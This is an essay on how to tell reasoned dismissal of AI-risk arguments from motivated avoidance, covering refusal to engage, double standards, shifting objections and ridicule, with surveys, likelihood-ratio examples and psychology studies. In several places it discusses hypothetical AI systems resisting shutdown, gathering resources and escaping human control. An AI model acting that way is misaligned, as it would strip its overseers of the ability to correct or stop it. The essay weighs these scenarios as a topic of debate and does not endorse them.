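The philosopher Jeremy Fantl accepts the conclusion Kripke's critics try to escape. *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (Fantl, 2024) summarizes his 2018 book. He calls people open-minded toward an argument if they are willing to lose confidence in their own view after spending time on the argument, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. He thinks that people who know an argument's conclusion is false should not be open-minded toward it in this sense, even on controversial subjects such as vaccination, global warming and who shot John F. Kennedy.

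Fantl argues that a clever person can usually build an argument that someone outside the field cannot answer. An amateur should therefore expect to meet such arguments even when their own belief is true, and meeting one is little evidence against that belief. Fantl also thinks it is sometimes better not to engage, because telling the other person that nothing will change your mind is likely to make the conversation useless, and hiding it can be manipulative. McCormick disagrees in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, arguing that people can engage with claims they know to be false and do some good without serious deception.

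If Fantl is right, a critic who complains that a skeptic has ignored an argument must also show that the skeptic does not know what they claim to know. This is a good reason not to treat refusing to engage as a fault in itself. But Fantl admits that people who only think they know the answer can misuse his principle, much as someone who wrongly thinks a gun is empty can misuse the rule that empty guns are safe.

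A review of Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more serious difficulty. An amateur can safely ignore a slick argument against climate science because climate scientists have examined such arguments and rejected them. Without that support, an amateur who is easily fooled by arguments against their belief may also have been fooled by the arguments for it. The reviewer warns that Fantl's view permits "a kind of ostrich epistemology", in which people acquire knowledge and then hide from anything that might take it away. Fantl accepts that an amateur who cannot find the flaw in an opposing argument may lose their knowledge on learning that an expert could not find it either.

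Amateurs who are skeptical about AI risk have no expert consensus to support them. The specialists in Field's survey were divided over whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. A skeptic could instead call the idea of machines taking over obviously absurd. Fantl thinks a sense of obviousness can sometimes be enough for knowledge, for example about whether an act is horribly wrong. But nobody has been able to check their intuitions against machines much more capable than people.

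### When every argument sounds convincing

Scott Alexander has defended a more modest policy, which he calls epistemic learned helplessness. He describes reading fringe theories of ancient history and finding them convincing, then finding the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep the belief he started with, which in ancient history meant trusting the mainstream experts.

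This is a good reason to decline a debate about AI. Someone who has been talked into several bad investments may sensibly refuse to let a fluent speaker convince them that AI could cause human extinction. Alexander takes AI risk seriously, so he did not invent the policy to defend skepticism about it.

But people who follow the policy of ignoring arguments they cannot judge still need a starting belief from somewhere. Historians broadly agree about ancient Egypt, while AI experts are divided about extinction. Someone who relies on the AI experts should therefore end up uncertain, and has no basis for calling the danger imaginary. The policy also has to cover reassuring arguments. A skeptic is not following it if they say they cannot judge Russell's argument about machines that resist being switched off, but are quickly persuaded by LeCun's argument that AI assistants will protect people.

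### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Some people refuse to engage because they think the argument for concern is a trick with large numbers. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for ten dollars and promises, in return, to use magical powers to save a quadrillion lives. The listener gives this only a one in a trillion chance of being true. But a quadrillion multiplied by one trillionth is 1,000, so paying appears to save 1,000 lives on average. If the listener lowers the probability, the stranger can promise more lives. Nearly everyone would keep the money, although philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the calculation.

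Some arguments for reducing existential risk have this form. Their premise is that trillions of people might live in the future, and their conclusion is that even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth more than almost anything else. A skeptic who distrusts such calculations has a reason to set those arguments aside.

Russell's argument does not depend on a tiny probability, and many researchers do not think the probability is tiny. Field cites an earlier AI Impacts survey in which roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. A homeowner who thought there was a 10% chance of a fire would not dismiss a smoke alarm salesman as a Pascal's mugger. The objection works only if the skeptic already has good grounds for thinking the probability is tiny. Someone who uses it to avoid hearing arguments about the probability is assuming what is in dispute.

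### What experts' unfamiliarity shows

The least concerned respondents to Field's survey were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Avoidance could explain this pattern, but the pattern is weak and has several other possible causes.

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the rest included around 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in one fellowship, Cambridge ERA:AI. About 90% of the people emailed did not reply. Field notes that the response rate is in line with similar surveys of AI experts, though a suspicious observer could count the people who didn't reply as refusing to engage.

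In the survey, 21% of respondents said they knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it, and the other 63% had at most heard the term. The abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the total share who had heard of it.

People who were more familiar with the concept tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Because the sample was small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.4.

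Ignorance and avoidance would both produce a correlation like this. Reasoned dismissal would too, if people who find the basic idea weak don't bother to learn its vocabulary.

Selection could also explain much of it. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and their field attracts worried people and teaches them these terms. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. If they were also one and a half standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, a hypothetical but modest gap, that small group would produce a correlation of about −0.18 across the whole sample, even if familiarity had no effect on opinion within either group.

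Someone could also have thought carefully about whether machines will resist being switched off without ever learning the term "instrumental convergence". Most respondents did not know the term, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what the term describes.

To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to offer the argument to people who don't know it. Those who were merely ignorant of it should be willing to read it, and some should become more worried, while those who were avoiding it should find reasons not to read it. Field gave respondents a short passage, which barely changed their views, but everyone who read it had already agreed to take a survey on AI safety.

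### When a refusal tells more

Refusing to engage with the arguments is better evidence of avoidance when the ordinary reasons for refusing do not apply. Lack of time or interest can explain why a hospital doctor has never read about AI risk. It is a poor explanation for someone who writes columns and gives interviews calling the worry foolish, because that person has already found time for the subject.

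Misstating the argument adds to the suspicion of avoidance. One of Field's respondents said the top misconception about AI risk is that machines will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. Russell's argument does not require consciousness or hatred of humans, so a critic who rejects only the film version has not answered it. Most people know the film version best, so a single misstatement may just show that the critic has not read much. Repeating the mistake a month after receiving a short correction is harder to excuse.

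How much a refusal shows also depends on the format of the invitation. A live debate takes preparation, rewards quick speaking and gives the other side publicity, so a person can turn one down for many reasons, as the psychologist Steven Pinker did with a stage debate. Most of these reasons don't apply to an invitation to read two pages and reply in writing at any time, so refusing that is more informative than refusing a debate.

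Suppose, using invented figures, that among public commentators, 40% of avoiders and 10% of reasoned dismissers would misstate the argument and also decline the two pages. The likelihood ratio would be 4, so an observer who saw a commentator do both should raise the probability that the commentator is an avoider from, say, 50% to 80%. In the earlier example, the refusal to debate had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raised that probability from 50% to 60%.

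The remaining 20% allows for the possibility that the refusal comes from contempt. An astronomer who writes against astrology may refuse to read even two pages in defense of horoscopes because she thinks the subject has had more attention than it deserves. But she could probably describe what astrologers believe, and cite tests they have failed as her reason for not reading the pages. An AI risk skeptic who can describe the argument accurately and give a comparable reason for expecting the two pages to be wrong may be refusing for the same kind of reason as the astronomer.

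## Does holding unwelcome arguments to a higher standard show avoidance?

Some skeptics do read the two pages and then find fault with every paragraph. If they are much less critical of articles that call AI safe, they show asymmetric scrutiny, which means examining unwelcome evidence more severely than welcome evidence.

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez produced this behavior in 1992 with a fake medical test, which the psychologist Dan Gilbert describes in a passage quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez told people the test was for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper that never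 changed color, so the result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The people with bad news waited much longer before accepting it, were more likely to repeat the test, and rated it as less accurate.

In another of their experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with damning information about him, and could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while people who liked him kept turning them over in search of something good to say. Their feelings about him biased when they stopped looking, which could happen even if they read every card correctly.

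According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they dislike (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002, *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*). The answer to the first question is nearly always yes, because some evidence supports all but the most outlandish claims, while the answer to the second is usually no, because almost any evidence has a weakness.

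Dawson and colleagues then showed that the second question can make people reason better. They used a questionnaire to class 44 students as high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions are. Each student then read a hypothesis about a group of monks and rabbis, either that every man low in lability had died early or that every man high in lability had. The student saw four cards, one per man, with lability on one side and age at death on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", and the student had to pick the two cards that would test the hypothesis.

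If the hypothesis is that all the men labeled "low" died early, the right cards to turn over are "low" and "late death", because a "low" man who died late would refute it. People usually miss the second card. When the hypothesis was about the other type of person, 10% of the students chose correctly, but 46% did when it implied that people like themselves die young. The threatened students wanted a counterexample, so they looked for one, which is the correct way to test the hypothesis.

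*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found that people given arguments about gun control and affirmative action argued against the claims they disliked and accepted the ones they liked without much criticism. Ratings that favor one's own side are ambiguous evidence of motivation, since prior beliefs alone can produce them, but here people also put their effort into only one side's arguments. Those with the strongest views and the most political knowledge were especially likely to end up more extreme. Later work has made this pattern look less general. In *The Fairest Test*, a political scientist from the same school recalls being surprised that studies of misinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic kept finding that beliefs often moved towards the evidence, even among skeptical people.

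### When extra checking is sensible

A surprising result is more likely to be a mistake than an expected one, so it deserves more checking. Suppose 5% of people have a disease, and a test for it is wrong 10% of the time. Of 1,000 people tested, 50 have the disease, and 45 of them correctly get a bad result. Of the 950 healthy people, 95 get a bad result by mistake. So 95 of the 140 bad results, or 68%, are wrong, compared with only 5 of the 860 good results.

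Someone with no feelings about the disease should therefore repeat the test after a bad result and go home after a good one. Ditto and Lopez's participants may have been doing the same. Most of them presumably felt well and did not expect to have a rare deficiency, so the blank strip surprised only one group. A serious illness also calls for action, which makes checking more worthwhile.

Renner's *Biased Reasoning* separated the effects of surprise and bad news by studying people who had their cholesterol measured twice at a community health screening. They discounted a bad first result only if they had not expected it, and a bad second result only if it disagreed with the first. They did not accept good news unconditionally either. This suggests that surprise explains much of what looks like wishful thinking. Surprise explains the card experiment less well, because students were randomly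 assigned to read a threatening hypothesis. Still, a healthy student might have found it implausible that people like her die young.

The arithmetic also shows which choices would reveal wishful thinking. In the example, one bad result leaves a 32% chance of having the disease. A second independent bad result raises it to 81%, and a third to 97%. A person who still asks for new tests after the third can no longer justify it by saying that bad results are usually mistakes. If a patient's symptoms make the disease 95% likely, the same calculation shows that 68% of good results are wrong, so a patient who gets one ought to repeat the test too. A patient who wants to be well would be tempted to skip the repeat.

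Welcome surprises are therefore more informative than unwelcome ones, but skeptics of AI risk encounter few of them because most skeptics both expect and hope to hear that the danger is small.

### How good objections can add up to a biased view

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends people who look harder at evidence against their beliefs, up to a point. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), he imagines Socrates giving Cebes, a character from Plato, an argument that people have immortal souls. Cebes is sure they do not. He might conclude that the argument must be flawed because its conclusion is false, without looking for the flaw. This is the dogmatism that Kripke's puzzle seems to permit. Or he might suspect a flaw, search harder than he otherwise would, and find a word that changes its meaning halfway through. In the second case, his prior belief explains why he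 searched, but he rejects the argument because of the flaw, which would be a flaw even if a believer in immortal souls pointed it out. Kelly says the same of someone who searched because they wanted the argument to fail.

Kelly finds the habit in science as well. Scientists spend little time looking for new explanations of facts that their accepted theory already explains, and a great deal of time on facts that don't fit it. He considers how long to spend on an argument a practical question, and the answer may depend, for example, on whether one has a plane to catch. A later response, *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), reads him as committed to the view that selective scrutiny is rational.

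But Kelly treats the confidence a person ends up with as a separate matter. His example is a state that has the death penalty and fewer murders than its neighbor. A believer in deterrence takes this as confirmation and looks no further, while a disbeliever looks for another explanation, perhaps finds a good one, and rightly gives deterrence less credit. Both have responded reasonably to the explanations they know about. But over the years, each will collect alternative explanations for facts that favor the other side and almost none for facts that favor their own.

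Suppose a skeptic reads ten alarming papers and ten reassuring papers about AI, and half of each group have a serious hidden flaw. She studies the alarming papers closely and finds all five flaws, but she skims the reassuring ones and finds only one. Her objections are all correct, yet she is left with five alarming papers and nine reassuring papers that seem sound. If she lets each paper that seems sound shift her odds by a factor of 1.5, the four extra reassuring papers multiply her odds in favor of safety by about five. Reading both groups equally closely would have left her odds unchanged.

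Kelly thinks that people who know about this tendency should be less confident in the beliefs it has favored. The skeptic can do this without rereading any papers or withdrawing any objections. She found flaws in half of the papers she studied closely, so she should expect flaws in about half of those she skimmed. An observer learns little about whether she is avoiding the conclusion by checking whether her objections are fair, and more by counting the faults she has found in papers she liked.

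### Asking for demonstrations

In arguments about AI, people often differ over what kind of evidence they require. Skeptics tend to ask for demonstrations, while people worried about the risks are more willing to accept a theoretical argument such as Russell's. The founders of Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work, have complained that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares never give meaningful empirical evidence for their view. Some people who discussed this complaint online thought it was false, and one thought the founders were so invested in their position that it was hard to believe they were writing in good faith.

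It is reasonable to want a demonstration, because theories about machines nobody has built are easy to get wrong, and each extra step can introduce another mistake. Someone who is this wary of theories in general will be unmoved by Russell's argument for reasons unrelated to its conclusion.

In a 2014 essay, Scott Alexander called the suspicious case an "isolated demand for rigor". He imagines a cattle thief who argues that everything is always changing, so the cow he took is no longer the cow its owner bought. The thief drops this theory when somebody takes one of his own cows. It may be a respectable theory of identity, but he uses it only when it benefits him.

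A skeptic's demand for demonstrations is isolated if they don't make the same demand on other subjects. Most people accept that a large nuclear war would be a catastrophe, although they have only theory and small precedents as evidence. A skeptic who accepts this does not require a full demonstration before believing in a disaster. They might reply that physicists have tested every part of the theory of nuclear weapons, while the theory of superintelligent machines is mostly untested. That is a good reply, and it replaces the demand for a full demonstration with a more precise demand for tests of the separate steps.

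Researchers can also meet the more precise demand, because they can test whether an AI system acts to prevent its own shutdown. They cannot demonstrate human extinction in advance, so a skeptic who insists on seeing it has set a standard that no evidence could satisfy while there is still time to act. This is an extreme case of asking Gilovich's question, "Must I believe this?"

Standards of evidence can also reasonably vary with the stakes. A government should want stronger evidence before it bans a technology than before it funds a study of it. If a skeptic asks for demonstrations only when somebody proposes a ban, the higher stakes may explain why.

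### Testing for a double standard

One can test whether a demand for rigor is isolated by seeing whether the person applies the same standard to a welcome claim with the same kind of support. For a skeptic who works in AI, a claim about enormous benefits is a natural choice. *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* (Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a prediction by Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, that AI might eradicate most forms of disease within ten years. An argument for that prediction needs about as many steps as an argument for catastrophe.

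| Step | Argument for catastrophe | Argument for cures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies build AI that outperforms people at most tasks | Companies build AI that outperforms people at most tasks |
| 2 | Its objectives leave out things that people value | It works out how to prevent or cure most diseases |
| 3 | It resists correction and gathers resources | Trials, regulators and factories quickly turn its ideas into treatments |
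| 4 | People permanently lose control | Most forms of disease disappear |

Suppose the engineer from the earlier sections rejects the argument for catastrophe because she thinks a chain of uncertain steps is weak. If she gives each of its four steps a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the whole chain has a 24% chance. The argument for cures also has a 24% chance if she gives its four steps the same odds. If she tells investors that AI will end most disease and tells reporters that the danger is speculation, she should explain to them why she treats the two arguments differently.

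She may have a reason to treat the two arguments differently. She might put the second step at 90% in the argument for cures and 10% in the argument for catastrophe, because she has seen AI help to design drugs and has always been able to correct the systems she built. Right or wrong, she could hold these beliefs without any wishful thinking. A difference in method would be harder to defend. If she multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one argument but judges the other by how plausible its ending sounds, her experience with AI systems cannot justify the difference, because the rules for combining probabilities are the same whether the last step is a cure or a disaster. In a fair test, she should therefore give a probability for every step of both arguments, and preferably state her standard before she knows which arguments she will apply it to.

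The comparison also has to suit the person. A translator who expects AI to take her job may dislike the argument that AI could cure diseases nearly as much as the argument that it could cause a catastrophe, because both assume machines that outperform people. A reassuring argument, such as LeCun's about protective AI assistants, would be a better match for her. His argument also has several steps, and nobody has shown that such assistants would work against machines more capable than people. If she asks for proof from Russell but not from LeCun, she is objecting to something other than the lack of proof.

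The weakest part of the test is deciding which claims have equal support, because the person running it also has a preferred conclusion. In a discussion of *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, one participant accepts that one side's arguments are sometimes obviously bad but thinks people claim this far more often than it is true. Someone who thinks Russell's argument is almost a proof will conclude that every skeptic has a double standard. It would help if a skeptic and a concerned person agreed on the pair of claims before anyone took the test.

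### The case against AI's critics

Kumar and colleagues, a group of faculty and students at Boston University, use comparisons like these to argue that intellectuals and artists on the left accept weak arguments against AI because it threatens their income and status. They also say that AI executives have probably talked themselves into their own predictions. They attack the arguments that language models are too unreliable for serious work, that the models do great harm to the environment, and that companies built them on stolen writing and art. They do not attack the argument for existential risk, and they list human extinction among the worries that deserve more attention. Their essay is a useful trial of the method, but it is not evidence that skeptics about existential risk are avoiding anything.

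Kumar and colleagues' environmental comparison is the better one. They calculate that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, against 14 tonnes a year for the average American, and that YouTube uses 100 times as much energy as all chatbots combined. They add that data centers had existed for decades, but people began to worry about them only after coming to dislike AI for other reasons. Most critics of AI enjoy YouTube, so a critic who condemns chatbots for their energy use but has never thought about video seems to have a double standard. The critic's best answer is that AI's environmental impact could double or triple in five years, which Kumar and colleagues accept and treat as a stronger argument. Ignoring YouTube is consistent with worrying about where energy use is heading, but not with claiming that every query damages the planet.

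The copyright comparison is weaker. Kumar and colleagues point out that intellectuals used to celebrate remixes, fan fiction and Napster, a service for sharing music files without paying, but now call it theft when a company trains a model on their work. But a critic might always have believed that ordinary people may copy from large companies but not the reverse. That principle may be mistaken, but under it Napster is acceptable and the training is not, so the critic has not changed standards. The two views may also come from different people, who can each be consistent even if their profession as a whole appears to have reversed itself. To show a double standard, Kumar and colleagues would need to find individuals who had expressed both views.

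Even where the double standard is real, they have to infer the motive behind it, and they offer some rival explanations themselves. Critics may know more than outsiders about the institutions that AI is affecting. It is "natural and probably rational", they write, to accept criticisms that everyone in one's social network endorses. They also suggest that some people consider AI so dangerous that any criticism is worth trying, and such a person may use a weak argument without believing it. A writer who feels threatened by AI, one who trusts her friends and one who will use any available argument could all share the same misleading figure about water.

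## Do shifting objections show avoidance?

The engineer from the earlier sections thinks AI will improve slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. When a concerned colleague offers reasons to expect sudden jumps, she says that AI will only ever be a tool with no goals of its own. He answers that too, and she says people could always switch it off. She has given three reasons without changing her conclusion. He begins to suspect that none of them was what convinced her, and that she would find a fourth if he answered the third.

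### Looking for a reason afterwards

Yudkowsky (2008) described this suspicion in *Is That Your True Rejection?* He had noticed that people who dismissed his ideas about superintelligence often cited his lack of a PhD. He thought most of them had immediately rejected the ideas for sounding like science fiction or a doomsday cult, and had looked for a justification afterwards. He used "true rejection" to mean whatever actually caused a person to reject an idea, which may not be the best reason they could give.

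Yudkowsky had two pieces of evidence. People did not object to his lack of a PhD when he wrote about human rationality. Critics had also told Eric Drexler, an early advocate of nanotechnology, to supply technical details or come back with a PhD. Drexler spent six years doing both, but Yudkowsky never heard that any of those critics changed their minds.

Readers' comments below the essay suggest other explanations. One reader argues that scientists ignored Drexler's book because it did not address the questions a chemist would ask, such as how to synthesize the structures. If so, the critics had no reason to change their minds. Another argues that doctoral students learn to be cautious about untested theories by building models and watching most of them fail. On this view, complaining about the missing PhD is a clumsy way of making a relevant point.

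People may hide their real reason for an objection, even from themselves, without that reason being a wish. Yudkowsky's list of hidden causes includes emotional commitment and self-deception, but also intuitions that are hard to put into words and patterns recognized from experience. The engineer may distrust the argument mainly because people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. That is a reason for a low prior, and her colleague's answers to her three technical points do not affect it. Yudkowsky suggests politely asking whether an intuition like this lies behind an objection. He also warns that analyzing someone's motives in public can quickly ruin the conversation.

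### Comparisons with science denial

Shifting objections also appear in a well-known checklist for science denial. *Denialism* (Diethelm and McKee, 2009) lists five characteristics: claims of conspiracy, fake experts, selective use of evidence, impossible expectations of research, and logical fallacies. People with impossible expectations demand evidence that research cannot supply. People who move the goalposts, a closely related tactic, ask for more each time someone meets their demand. As an example of the harm denial can do, Skeptical Science's *The 5 characteristics of scientific denialism* describes Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who disputed that HIV causes AIDS, and cites an estimate that the resulting policies caused more than 330,000 deaths.

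The checklist is a poor guide to the dispute over AI risk. Diethelm and McKee chose examples in which there is "an overwhelming consensus on the evidence among scientists", so they could assume that the objectors were wrong. AI experts have no such consensus about extinction. The examples also show only how deniers behave, but calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often honest dissenters do the same things. In *The Denialism Frame*, a guest post on climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, West (2016) calls the whole approach "inadequately testable".

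The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists could reasonably defend a theory by changing their supporting assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he divided a research program into a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of assumptions that scientists adjust when predictions fail. He thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one, even though they had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit it. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) said that all theories are "born refuted and die refuted".

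Lakatos called a program progressive if its new versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the changes only cover up known problems. The engineer might drop the claim that AI will have no goals and say instead that AI agents will pursue goals only within the tasks people assign them. Researchers can test that, so her new position is more informative. If she says instead that AI's goals will somehow turn out not to matter, she has protected her conclusion without predicting anything.

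### The main objections

Yampolskiy collected more than thirty objections to concern about AI risk and sorted them into six categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Priorities | Superintelligence is too far away; other problems are more important |
| Technical | Superintelligence is impossible; AI can be just a tool; people can always turn it off |
| AI safety | Safety research cannot be done yet; AI can never be made safe |
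| Ethical | Superintelligence will be benevolent; smarter beings deserve to win |
| Biased | Most AI researchers are not worried; talk of risk will endanger funding |
| Miscellaneous | Regulation will prevent problems; ordinary AI research will solve them |

Only some of these objections imply that the risk is low. Someone who says that other problems are more important may still think AI is quite dangerous. Someone who thinks smarter beings deserve to win may expect them to replace humanity, and the claim that AI can never be made safe is a reason to worry more. If the engineer moves from "people can turn it off" to "climate change is more important", she is no longer arguing about whether the danger is real, but about whether it deserves attention. Her colleague should ask whether she has conceded that the danger is real, because "I'm still not convinced" could refer to either question.

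A skeptic may also move to a new objection without agreeing that the last one was answered. Yampolskiy's replies are often brief. He answers the claim that people can always turn AI off by pointing out that computer viruses are simple malevolent AIs and people cannot just turn them off. The engineer could respond that a virus can run on millions of ordinary computers, while the most capable AI models need specialized hardware. Yampolskiy also writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Anyone who believes this will tend to see a new objection as an evasion, even if the answer to the last one was weak.

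### Different objections, one underlying belief

Two objections that sound different may depend on the same belief. Koçak and colleagues found examples of this when they studied nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models separately split the summaries into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared and combined their results. The models classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment.

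The study found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models compared 9,182 pairs of opposing conclusions from different speakers and classified 82% as contradictory. They then identified which premises clashed, and which of those clashes would disappear if the speakers resolved another one. On average, 40% of the root disagreements, those that did not depend on any other, were about cause and effect, and 26% were about forecasts. Only 19% were about current facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises.

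The models then grouped each side's arguments by the chain of cause and effect they relied on. The researchers matched the two sides' lists by hand and described the central dispute as design versus emergence. Optimists tended to see AI as something its makers can understand and control. Five guests, for example, argued that people seek dominance because of evolution, and that a designed machine would have no such drive. Pessimists tended to see AI as a process that can produce abilities and failures nobody planned. An earlier version of the study, by Koçak and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion and also found little disagreement about moral values.

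LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed on seven points, but four of them depended on whether superintelligence will arrive gradually. LeCun argued that engineers can add safeguards step by step, that they can build in obedience, and that AI will become safer as it improves, as jet engines did. If LeCun turned to safeguards after an opponent answered the point about jet engines, he might seem to be changing his position, but he would still be defending his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually. The opponent would do better to look for the crux, the question whose answer would change LeCun's mind about the main issue. Whether superintelligence will arrive gradually is a good candidate.

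This study can't show whether any guest was avoiding an argument. It compares statements made mostly in separate interviews, so it doesn't record what people do after someone answers their objection. The models also filled in at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions, on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent, so a guest who was making up reasons on the spot could look more logical than they were. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 reconstructed arguments without reservation, but they checked them against the models' summaries, not the original interviews. To study shifting objections, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and record how confident they were before and after each answer.

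### Why several objections can be reasonable

In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, says that doomsday scenarios require a long series of conditions, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse". A skeptic who doubts three of the conditions has three objections and will usually raise them one at a time in conversation, so someone who seems to be retreating from one objection to the next may just be listing them.

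Suppose the engineer thinks each of her three objections has an 80% chance of being decisive, meaning that it would rule out a catastrophe by itself. If the objections are independent and she has no other doubts, her estimate of the risk should be the chance that all three fail, which is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If her colleague convinces her that the first objection is wrong, her estimate should rise to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If she gives up the second objection as well, it should rise to 20%.

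Moving to the next objection is therefore coherent if her estimate rises. If she agrees that the first objection has failed but still puts the risk at 0.8%, either her estimate never depended on that objection or she has not taken in what she conceded. If her colleague gives a partial answer that lowers her confidence in the first objection from 80% to 50%, her estimate should rise only to 2%.

An observer can easily miss this change, because the engineer may call a catastrophe very unlikely at both 0.8% and 4%, even though the second estimate is five times the first. Her colleague needs to ask for a number before and after the discussion. Raising another objection is weak evidence of avoidance. If 90% of avoiders and 80% of reasoned dismissers would do it, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and a 50% suspicion of avoidance rises to 53%. Conceding the objection but refusing to change the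 number is stronger evidence. If 60% of avoiders and 20% of dismissers would do that, the ratio is 3 and the suspicion rises to 75%. These percentages are invented, and some people who don't adjust their estimates may not think in probabilities.

But the engineer's objections are probably not independent. Field found that experts who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that people could always turn them off. Field describes two groups of beliefs, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. In the extreme case, all of the engineer's objections would depend on one belief, that AI will stay controllable. If she gives that belief an 80% chance, the risk is already 20%, not 0.8%. And if her colleague refutes it, all three objections fail, so she can't fall back on the second or third.

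The calculation also assumes only one route to catastrophe. Yampolskiy argues that there are a great many, and criticizes skeptics who find a weakness in one and dismiss the rest. For example, even if AI has no desire for power, someone could still cause a catastrophe by deliberately building a dangerous system. If the engineer's objections apply to only one route, she needs to add the risk from the others.

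### Claims about what AI will never do

Skeptics sometimes say that AI is not dangerous because it cannot do a certain task, and then AI does it. Yampolskiy traces one such claim to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that the Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". More recently, an anonymous respondent to Field's survey, published in February 2025, wrote that current language models lacked the reasoning abilities needed to "synthesise new knowledge". By December 2026, AI systems had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. The respondent may have been right about those earlier models, but the limitation no longer supports an argument that AI is safe.

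A skeptic who had relied on this limitation could respond in three ways. The first is to admit that AI can now do the task and raise their estimate of the risk.

The second is to admit it but explain why the task was never decisive. A skeptic might say that solving mathematical problems is very different from acting independently in the world. Field's respondent could say this without inventing a new objection, having also written in the same reply that intelligence and autonomy are separate and that language models have no motives of their own. But a skeptic who had been counting the limitation as a reason for confidence must now give up that confidence. If the engineer's objection was never decisive, she should never have lowered her estimate of the risk from 4% to 0.8% because of it. She should now say 4%, just as she would if the objection had been good and had since failed. She can justify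 a lower number only if she has learned something that strengthens her other objections.

The third response is to switch to a new task without saying so. The skeptic stops mentioning new knowledge and says, as confidently as before, that AI will never run a laboratory or show real curiosity. This is the most suspicious of the three responses, especially if repeated, because failed predictions should make the skeptic less sure about the next one. An observer needs the whole record to judge this, since people remember the predictions that failed and may forget the tasks that AI still cannot do.

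When a skeptic moves to a new task that AI supposedly can't do, that task should also be relevant to the danger. Yampolskiy quotes scholars who claimed that many qualities are unique to humans, including imagination, wisdom "and even humor". He replies that most safety researchers are not worried about whether a deadly superintelligence has a better sense of humor. An AI could presumably gather resources and resist shutdown without a sense of humor, so a skeptic who moves from planning to humor has picked an objection that would not make people safer even if it were true.

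Skeptics can make silent replacement harder by saying in advance what would change their minds. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* accuses supporters of a popular neuroscience theory of changing their assumptions whenever the data do not fit, and similarly recommends that they fix those assumptions before the experiment. Field's survey did part of this for AI by defining artificial general intelligence as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A respondent who said that such systems were too far away to worry about could not easily claim, if they then arrived, to have meant something else.

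## What do anger, ridicule and fear reveal?

When her colleague asks for a number again, the engineer laughs and asks whether he has joined a cult. He suspects that his question made her uncomfortable. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide from PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, supports his suspicion. According to the guide, most people first respond to the subject with ridicule and disbelief. Some accuse people who are worried of being a cult or part of an industry plot. This may come from fear, because dismissing the messenger is easier than accepting the message.

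Nobody seems to have counted how often people who have weighed an AI risk argument and rejected it react with anger, ridicule or fear, but there are good reasons to think it happens often.

People laugh at claims that strike them as absurd. PauseAI mentions that people laughed on camera at the White House when someone first raised the risk from AI there. People who laugh when they first hear the claim can't have reviewed the arguments carefully, but they aren't necessarily afraid either, since the idea sounds like the plot of a film. Their laughter mostly shows that they already thought the claim was unlikely.

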